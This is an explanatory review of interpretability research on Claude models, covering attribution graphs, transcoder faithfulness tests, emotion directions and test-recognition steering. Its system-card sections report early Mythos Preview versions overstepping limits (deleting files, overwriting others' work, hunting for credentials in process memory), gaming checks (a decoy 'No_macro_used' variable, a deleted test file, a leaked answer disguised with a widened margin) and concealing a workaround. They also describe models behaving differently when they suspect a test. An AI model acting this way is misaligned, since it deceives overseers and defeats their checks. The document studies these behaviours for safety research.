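| Concealing a broken rule | Mythos Preview | Coding sessions | Active features, verbaliser | None reported |
| Searching for marking criteria | Mythos Preview | An active feature | Active feature | None reported |
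| Signs of distress | Both | The model's written reasoning | Active features, emotion directions | None reported |

Unlike the best-supported Haiku cases, none of these cases combines a traced path with an intervention. The two cards are examples of Anthropic's practice, not a complete record of it.

### Two errors traced to stored answers

An automated audit, in which another AI model tests Opus 4.6 in invented situations, found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 claimed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers first found active features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was lying.

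The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause. The model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active at that point. When it reported the result, it drew on both this feature and one for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's output, and gave its earlier answer. In Anthropic's examples, the deception features are active on the tokens after "491", too late to have produced that number.

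On those later tokens, the verbaliser described a deceptive response. The researchers also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote doubts such as "are you sure?". Anthropic concludes that the model did not intend to deceive but then recognised that its report was misleading. The claim about intent is better supported than the claim about recognition because it rests on a traced path, whereas features for deception could be active simply because the text now contained a false statement. Anthropic does not report suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492, and it does not explain why the earlier answer outweighed the tool's.

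According to the graph, the error arose because the model was able to solve the problem early and kept the answer. An investigator who had looked only at active features could easily have blamed a disposition to deceive.

The other graph concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer but repeatedly wrote another, with growing signs of alarm. In one geometry problem, it kept calculating an area of 24 but writing 48, and at one point suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48, which training had wrongly rewarded. In the graph, the "48" traced back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the rewarded answer.

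In both errors, therefore, an answer that was already present when the model read the question overrode information that came later. The stored answer was right in the tool case but wrong in the geometry problem. Anthropic does not report suppressing "say 48", which would have been an obvious test.

Anthropic later revised its account of thrashing because Mythos Preview also thrashed on ordinary variable names in code. Wrongly marked answers are therefore only one cause, and memorised sequences may be a more general one. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's.

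Early versions of Opus 4.6 also answered some English messages in other languages. One message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia was active and the verbaliser described the text as Russian from the word "next", before the mention of vodka. In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the verbaliser mentioned the eventual language well before the reply. The model apparently guessed the user's language from very slight cues, but it would take an intervention to show whether the guess caused the switch.

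### Recognising a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model so often wrote that it might be in an evaluation.

Anthropic tested how much this recognition matters by steering against it. As Maar and colleagues had done with rhyme sounds, the researchers found a direction v by subtraction, this time taking the model's activity on prompts describing an ordinary situation from its activity on matching prompts describing a test. They then removed some of v from the residual stream while the model worked:

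h′ = h − 0.1 v

The vector v is scaled so that a strength of 1 matches the average size of the activity in the model's middle layer. At strengths much above 0.1, the model began to write garbled or odd text. As a control, the researchers steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

One of four directions for test recognition in Opus 4.6 had a clear effect. Removing it made the model mention tests less often and led to what Anthropic calls a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and from following harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation.

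This could mean that Opus 4.6 would help with misuse more often outside tests. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognises harmful requests, in which case the same suspicion would protect against misuse in deployment. The steering results fit both explanations.

In three scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero under every kind of steering. In many of the steered blackmail transcripts, however, the verbaliser still detected signs of test recognition, which may explain the low rate of blackmail.

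The verbaliser probably overstates how often this happened, however. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description mentioned a test. If the tool gave a false alarm on 1% of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing.

Anthropic used the verbaliser to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test in its automated audits. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, it found signs of recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model's text didn't mention a test. Another 9.4% were unclear. In ordinary coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs, so the verbaliser doesn't report test recognition indiscriminately. But a separate probe for test recognition agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's results.

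Steering against three related directions again moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly help with misuse. But no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate remained below that of unsteered Opus 4.6.

Training can strengthen a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared the model's features at different stages of training and reported a dramatic increase in those for recognising a test. It made the same comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 and found no especially worrying pattern.

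### Emotion directions and signs of distress

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "desperate" or "calm". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction per emotion, which responded to the meaning of a text as well as its wording. For example, in messages about taking a painkiller, activity along these directions changed with the dose.

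The researchers then tested whether these directions affect the model's stated preferences. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They used the choices to calculate an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to have low ones (−0.74).

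Next, they steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over a rival half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, a direction's correlation with the original ratings closely predicted the effect of steering with it.

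Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion directions influence how often the model flatters users, attempts blackmail or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. This is causal evidence about behaviour that matters for safety, though it comes only from steering. They stress that these results don't show that the model feels anything. The directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, including other people's emotions, so they don't represent a lasting mood.

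The evidence for distress in the system cards is weaker. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but it was also active during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. In 40 examples of thrashing by Mythos Preview, activity along directions such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong answer and returned to normal once the model recovered.

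In another Mythos Preview transcript, a tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. Activity along the "frustrated" direction peaked early, while "desperate" built up gradually and "sorry" rose as the model drafted an apology. The model had also written comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code. Those words would themselves activate the "desperate" direction, so its activity may partly reflect what the model had written. Anthropic reports no steering experiments on the thrashing or on this transcript.

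### Calmness, destructive actions and concealment

Anthropic steered with emotion directions when it investigated destructive actions by Mythos Preview. In coding sessions, early versions had sometimes deleted files or overwritten another developer's work without permission. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and let the model continue from there many times.

Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model more likely to take the destructive action. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made it less likely. Anthropic calls the effect of emotions "somewhat unexpected". Positive emotions probably had this effect because they also reduced deliberation, which makes the model notice risks.

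In transcripts without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity along positive directions and lower activity along negative ones, so the effect is less likely to be an artefact of steering. But the researchers had searched a large set of directions for those with reliable effects, and they did not trace a path from calmness to the decision to act.

Another experiment shows that a feature's label can be misleading about its effect on behaviour. The user had asked Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the system for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points. Strengthening this feature made the model stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse, rather than search more. Suppressing it also reduced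 the search, because looking in protected places no longer came up as an option and the model used ordinary methods instead.

The feature seems to represent both the idea of a forbidden action and disapproval of it. Weak activity can introduce the idea of the action, while strong activity can trigger a refusal. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. An auditor who sees such a feature active therefore can't tell whether it is making the action more or less likely.

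This problem affects the evidence for concealment, which comes from two coding sessions with early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model found a way to edit files without permission and designed its workaround to delete itself afterwards, writing that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active, and the verbaliser described a clean-up to avoid detection. In the other session, the model accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to read and submitted it with a widened margin of error to make it look less suspicious.

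In the second session, the internal evidence helps separate the accident from what followed. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the database query that exposed the answer, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model's reasoning already showed an intention to avoid suspicion, with a margin meant to look "tight but not implausibly tight". The interpretation of the first session relies more on the internal evidence, since the model had given an innocent reason for its clean-up. Neither session included an intervention to show that the features caused the concealment, and Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

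Researchers sometimes discovered a behaviour through the features. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and distress, and selected transcripts where one was unusually active. A Claude model sorted these and discarded uninteresting cases, such as fiction. A feature for strategic manipulation led researchers to a transcript where Mythos Preview searched for files containing the marking criteria and found them. In another, more ordinary case, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so Mythos Preview emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this.

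The verbaliser's descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes thought about how its work would be marked without writing this down. In one task, the user had forbidden macros (small automated programs), but the model used them and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The verbaliser described the variable as a signal to possible checkers. In another task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and about a tenth of the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned marking. The autoencoder had no active feature for marking, which Anthropic attributes to the autoencoder's limits. The system prompt had mentioned a reward for passing tests, so information about marking could have been present without affecting the deletion. Anthropic did not test for a causal effect in either case.

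### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers looked for representations that Sonnet 4.5 can put into words. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these representations to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately, unlike processes such as posture control, which go unnoticed.

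The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. At each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream would change the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where t′ is the same token as t or a later one. To read the activity h at layer ℓ, they compute

softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

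where norm rescales the list of numbers and W turns it into a score for each word or other token. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. The lens replaces everything after layer ℓ with one average effect, so unlike an attribution graph it doesn't show which later steps carry a concept to the output.

In one test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one, although neither number appeared in the text. The lens can therefore show intermediate results as well as predictions of the next word.

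To test whether such representations affect reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in the model's activations, it answered "Rugby". In a test with 14 categories, the replacement word became one of the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

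This success was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on the words the model writes. They therefore took a general representation of each concept from prompts asking the model to talk about it, and split it into a part that could be built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength succeeded in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped it from changing the relevant lens directions later on.

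The comparison shows that a small part of a concept's representation controls whether the model can name the concept, although using the same lens to split the representation makes that result more likely. The timing of another effect is harder to attribute to the choice of directions. After the researchers injected "lightning" while the model read a question about hidden thoughts, the model named lightning when it reached the point of reporting a thought, but did not write the word earlier in its reply.

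The lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias" in a model with a planted motive to please reward models. In some alignment tests of production models, it showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This is a stronger reason for concern than an active feature alone, because the intervention changed the model's behaviour. However, the lens can miss concepts that take more than one token to write.

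### Evidence beyond Anthropic

As with Haiku, outsiders can't repeat these analyses. For the workspace study, Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the comparison with the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary provides outside scrutiny but not an independent replication.

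OpenAI traced misaligned answers to autoencoder features in models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning. Anthropic's documents can't show whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or another developer has traced a circuit in a model it offers to customers. They also provide no evidence that the mechanisms found in Claude exist in those companies' models.

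## Tests of whether traced circuits are the model's own

Anthropic reported no interventions for its graphs of later models, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on Haiku. Trust in either set of results therefore depends on how well the method has worked where researchers could check it.

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which many different algorithms can do. He adds that a transcoder can diverge only so far, because it has to match the model's activity after every layer and not only at the end. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Even so, Olah and others have built small examples in which a transcoder matches the output of every layer but computes it differently from the model.

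### How much of the computation the features capture

The replacement model picks the same next token as the original about half the time. This is a strict measure, since one error in any layer can change the token. Ameisen and colleagues also use two less strict scores, which measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features.

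Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path has three steps and that a fifth of the input at each step comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so about half of the influence on the output starts at an error node somewhere along the way. In one real graph for the 18-layer model, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with one transcoder per layer. Even with the better transcoder, almost two-fifths of the influence had no traceable origin.

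Pruning removes more of the circuit. For a prompt with an invented acronym, the standard setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and reached 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues didn't score the simplified diagrams they published, because these leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

A traced circuit sometimes lacks the part needed to explain the model's behavior. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

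Matching a model's output more closely doesn't necessarily give a better graph. In a 2025 joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, hosted on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of transcoders for GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to match both each layer's output and the model's final predictions. The gap between the model's predictions and those made with the transcoders shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

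### Why the model attended where it did

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which Ameisen and colleagues say makes them "essentially useless" for many prompts. One example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not another.

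In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as in the experiment on questions with a stated harmful purpose. If features *f* with activations *a* are active at the attending token, and features *g* with activations *b* at the earlier one, the score is

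Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention to that token.

The researchers also had to find out which heads carried each arrow in the graph. Information can pass between two distant layers through any sequence of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. With ten heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers allow 11⁵, or 161,051, routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore put a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each arrow spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, these arrows also pass through the MLPs' nonlinearities, so the researchers could no longer use the simple multiplication that transcoders make possible. The resulting explanations may hold only for the prompt studied.

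For "Aunt Sally", the attention heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku gave generic aunt names instead. To get this result, they had to edit between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they stopped the other heads from adjusting, so the other heads had probably been compensating for the edit.

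The method also supported two earlier guesses. On the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of attention heads converted smallness into largeness, guided partly by "opposite" features at the attending token. Suppressing those features made Haiku give synonyms of "petit". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. The researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other tokens.

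When the researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", some of its attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and others when they clashed. The researchers call these concordance and discordance heads. They had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it did. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' input changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by recognising numbers that go up in fives, without first computing the sum. An ordinary attribution graph would have shown the same banana features leading to "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other, with no reason for the difference.

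Later work from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, applies the method to verse and describes an attention head that attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". A feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line contributes to the attention score. The original rhyme graphs had to take links of this kind as given. A head divides its attention among all earlier tokens, so a high score at one token matters only if the others score lower. Researchers using the method still have to look for these effects by hand.

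### How a two-step circuit becomes a one-step circuit

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, which comes from the way they are built. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates it on a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew the right answer. The network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

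e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | Active in the first layer | e + f + g + h − 1 | Output i |
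|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | e and h | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | e | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | none | −1 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. When the training penalty on active features was strong enough, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table made of eight first-layer features. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four each activated when one of the pairs was equal, and corrected the intermediate values.

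A graph drawn from this transcoder would have arrows straight from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate values e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it. Transcoders trained separately for each layer, which could not write the answer a layer early, also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

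Training favours the shortcut because of how the penalty on active features works. In Anthropic's design, the penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. If a feature writes with strength w to each of N layers, this length is

√(w² + w² + … + w²) = w√N

whereas N separate features, one per layer, have a total length of wN. For four layers, that is 2w against 4w. The real penalty also levels off for large values, but the single feature stays cheaper. So an early feature that is already active can take over work from later layers at little extra cost.

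A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for ordinary language, so the researchers looked for signs of the same problem in real models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoder had similar numbers throughout. In cross-layer graphs for dozens of prompts on Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

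The two kinds of graph also showed different mechanisms for how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". In the per-layer graph, this word came from features for forms of "sell" and general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent of these verb features and looked like pure memorisation. But when the researchers suppressed the verb features, Gemma favoured "selling" over "sell", and a similar edit had a similar effect on a licence they had invented. The verb features therefore seem to correspond to something in the model. The researchers accept that they can't be certain which graph is right, because nobody knows the true circuit.

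Ameisen and colleagues had seen a milder case in the Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph didn't show this interaction. They had also counted shorter paths as an advantage of their cross-layer design. For one prompt, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Some of that reduction comes from merging real repetitions of the same feature, but some could come from skipping steps the model takes.

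### Which surprises this bias threatens

The bias removes intermediate steps, and nothing in the toy network suggests that it would add false ones. This criticism therefore does little to weaken the evidence for the rhyme plan. A transcoder biased toward shortcuts would more easily have linked "grab it" directly to the final "rabbit" than added features for the word at the line break. The bias would also tend to hide the other intermediate steps that appeared in the graphs, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt, preeclampsia, and the division by five behind the false cosine.

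A transcoder can merge or skip steps, so the findings at risk are those that depend on a direct route or a missing step. The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" could be a two-step route that the transcoder merged into one. In the model with a planted motive, "chocolate" appeared to come from habit, but a transcoder that skipped the motive would have produced the same picture. The same doubt applies to the claims that Haiku guessed a cosine without calculating anything and that it spelled out a hidden word without representing the word's meaning, although its delayed refusal fits the second claim.

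A search for hidden motives could miss one if the traced graph leaves out an intermediate step. For example, a model might go from a request to a concealed aim and then to an answer, while the graph shows only the request leading to the answer.

Olah's note shows why "hides but doesn't invent" needs a qualification. His model turns each number in a list into its absolute value, and it handles every number separately:

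yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random lists learns exactly this. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, make up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and wrote out the whole answer. The original model has no such feature. The penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so it favours memorising a common input.

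The invented feature in this case is a memorised answer. Like the skipped steps, it makes a model look more like a lookup table than it is. This is a reason for caution about the "6+9" features in Haiku's arithmetic, though their reuse outside arithmetic problems is some evidence that they are the model's own.

Olah suggests testing how each output responds to small changes in each input. Nudging the first number changes only the first output in the original model, but changes the first three when the memorising feature is present. Penalising this difference during training removed the false feature in his example, though he presents the result as preliminary. For cross-layer transcoders, the Boolean study proposes penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately, or limiting how many layers it can reach, but had not tested either.

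*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, without a replacement model, so every unit in a circuit is part of the original model. The paper reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough for a circuit on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Neurons may be harder to name, since Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave more interpretable units than neurons did.

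### Which interventions could have failed

Suppressing a feature weakens the next one in the graph almost automatically, and the way Ameisen and colleagues make their edits shows why. They choose a range of layers, calculate the edited MLP outputs for that range once, and hold them fixed while the original model runs on from the end of the range. If they multiply a feature's activation *a* by *m*, the input to the next feature changes by

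(m − 1) · a · w

where *w* is the same connection strength that they used to draw the arrow. When the next feature reads from the layer where the edit ends, agreement is guaranteed.

A change in the model's output is better evidence because the edit has to pass through later MLPs that the graph replaced. Those MLPs could cancel the edit or respond to it in a way the graph doesn't include.

The researchers also ran broader tests than the case studies. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the effects in the right order. Some of that agreement must have been guaranteed in advance. The graph's influence scores also predicted effects on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct arrows did.

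In a harder test, researchers made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity better, but they were slightly worse at matching the direction of its response and much worse at matching the size. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the mechanism is right, and a graph is more trustworthy for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

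Effects on the output are also limited as evidence, since a model's output may hardly change when one of several sufficient routes fails. Swaps are a stricter test than suppression because the predicted result is a particular new answer. Most damage that could stop Haiku from answering "Austin" would not make it answer "Sacramento".

### What the same methods find in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a problem similar to one shown by a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and found apparently significant brain activity, because they had tested so many points in the brain that some appeared active by chance.

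Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing about language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activity and whether the review was positive. They deliberately made no correction for the number of tests, and several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction would remove most of these, since testing 600 combinations would produce about 30 passes by chance. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The activity of a random network still carries information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use that information.

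The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only effects larger than those found in the copy. The paper reports that, for probes, this removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. It also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers, and in which circuit searches found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour.

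Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with per-layer transcoders and raw neurons, but they report no comparison with a randomised model. This omission matters most for feature labels. In arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every possible prompt, they found that they had mislabelled many features by relying on example texts alone, such as a "6+9" feature they had labelled as detecting sums ending in 5. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be among dozens of similar refusal features, for which no complete set of prompts exists.

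The rhyme experiments are less vulnerable to the random-network objection, because a random network doesn't write couplets that an injected "green" could redirect. A more useful control would be to inject or suppress unrelated features in Haiku at the same strength, as Jacopin did in small open models. Even that couldn't show that a circuit is the only one able to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, because large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour on its own.

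### Replications on other models

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the method on a circuit that other researchers had already partly worked out. To continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" correctly, GPT-2 has to produce a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons together favour later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time.

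The most influential features promoted large numbers, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. However, some promoted the same numbers whatever the starting year, and others worked only for a narrow range of starting years, including one that contributed only when the year was 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

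The method thus recovered the general idea of the circuit but made it look more like a set of special cases, which is the error we would expect from the toy examples. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner result. It also measured each feature's direct contribution to the output scores without intervening on the features, so the odd ones may matter less than their ranking implies.

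The joint report also describes the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, along with direct shortcuts. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, features for clause boundaries help determine how the model reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Editing these features changed the continuation. For words rhyming with "bent", models seem to use features for endings such as "-nt" and "-en" as well as for the full "-ent" rhyme. The researchers don't know whether the models combine these rough clues or the transcoder has split one rhyme feature into pieces.

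These replications are only partly independent, since several of the report's authors had developed the method at Anthropic. They concede a good deal to its critics, writing that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, as when a smooth representation of numbers becomes a list of lookup features. They also acknowledge that a graph shows how the model handled one prompt, such as 57 + 39, rather than how it adds in general, and that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuit.

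In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues defend the graphs as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. They consider the existing tools imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. That defence is much stronger for the planned rhyme, which the researchers tested in Haiku itself, than for a graph published without an intervention.

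## Whether the surprises cluster in harmless abilities

The best-tested surprise in Haiku, its planning of rhymes, is a harmless ability. Another well-known finding, the parallel paths it uses for addition, also concerns an ability. If language models were surprising only in their abilities, safety researchers could worry less about the behaviour that circuit tracing can't yet reach. But surprises may also cluster in abilities because the method, or the people using it, rarely had the chance to find a surprising disposition.

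### The ten case studies compared

Lindsey and colleagues studied ten behaviours. In the table below, "natural" mechanisms came from the model's ordinary training, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers trained in the "planted" mechanisms for an experiment. The expectations column follows the paper's list of unexpected discoveries wherever the list mentions the case.

| Behaviour | Kind | Origin | What the researchers expected | Tested by intervention? |
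|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas | Ability | Natural | The two-step route, but not the separate "say a capital" step | Yes |
| Writing a rhyming couplet | Ability | Natural | Improvisation, which was wrong | Yes |
| Giving the opposite of "small" in three languages | Ability | Natural | Most of the mechanism | Yes |
| Adding 36 and 59 | Ability | Natural | Not the overall structure | Yes |
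| Suggesting a symptom to check | Ability | Natural | Most of the mechanism | Yes |
| Declining to answer about unknown people | Disposition | Natural | That famous names suppress the "unknown name" features, but not general "known answer" features | Yes, with one failed prediction |
| Refusing to write a dangerous advertisement | Disposition | Natural | The outline, but not the split between recognising harm and refusing | Yes |
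| Partly complying with a disguised request | Breakdown of a disposition | Natural | The outline, but not the role of a new sentence | Partly |
| Working backward from a user's answer | Unclear | Natural | The mechanism | Yes |
| Pleasing reward models | Disposition | Planted | The motive, but not its constant activity | Yes |

The paper lists three cases in which the main outline of the mechanism surprised the team: the rhyme, the addition and the planted motive. Part of the surprise in the addition case was how Haiku handles a sum inside a longer calculation. On "(4 + 5) * 3", which Haiku correctly completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9". When other features signal that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed the next step. Lindsey and colleagues base this description on the graph alone.

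By that list, two of the five abilities held a large surprise, and none of the three natural dispositions did. The numbers are too small to establish a pattern. If two surprises fell at random among these eight cases, the chance that both would land on abilities is

5/8 × 4/7 ≈ 0.36

so luck alone would produce this result more than a third of the time.

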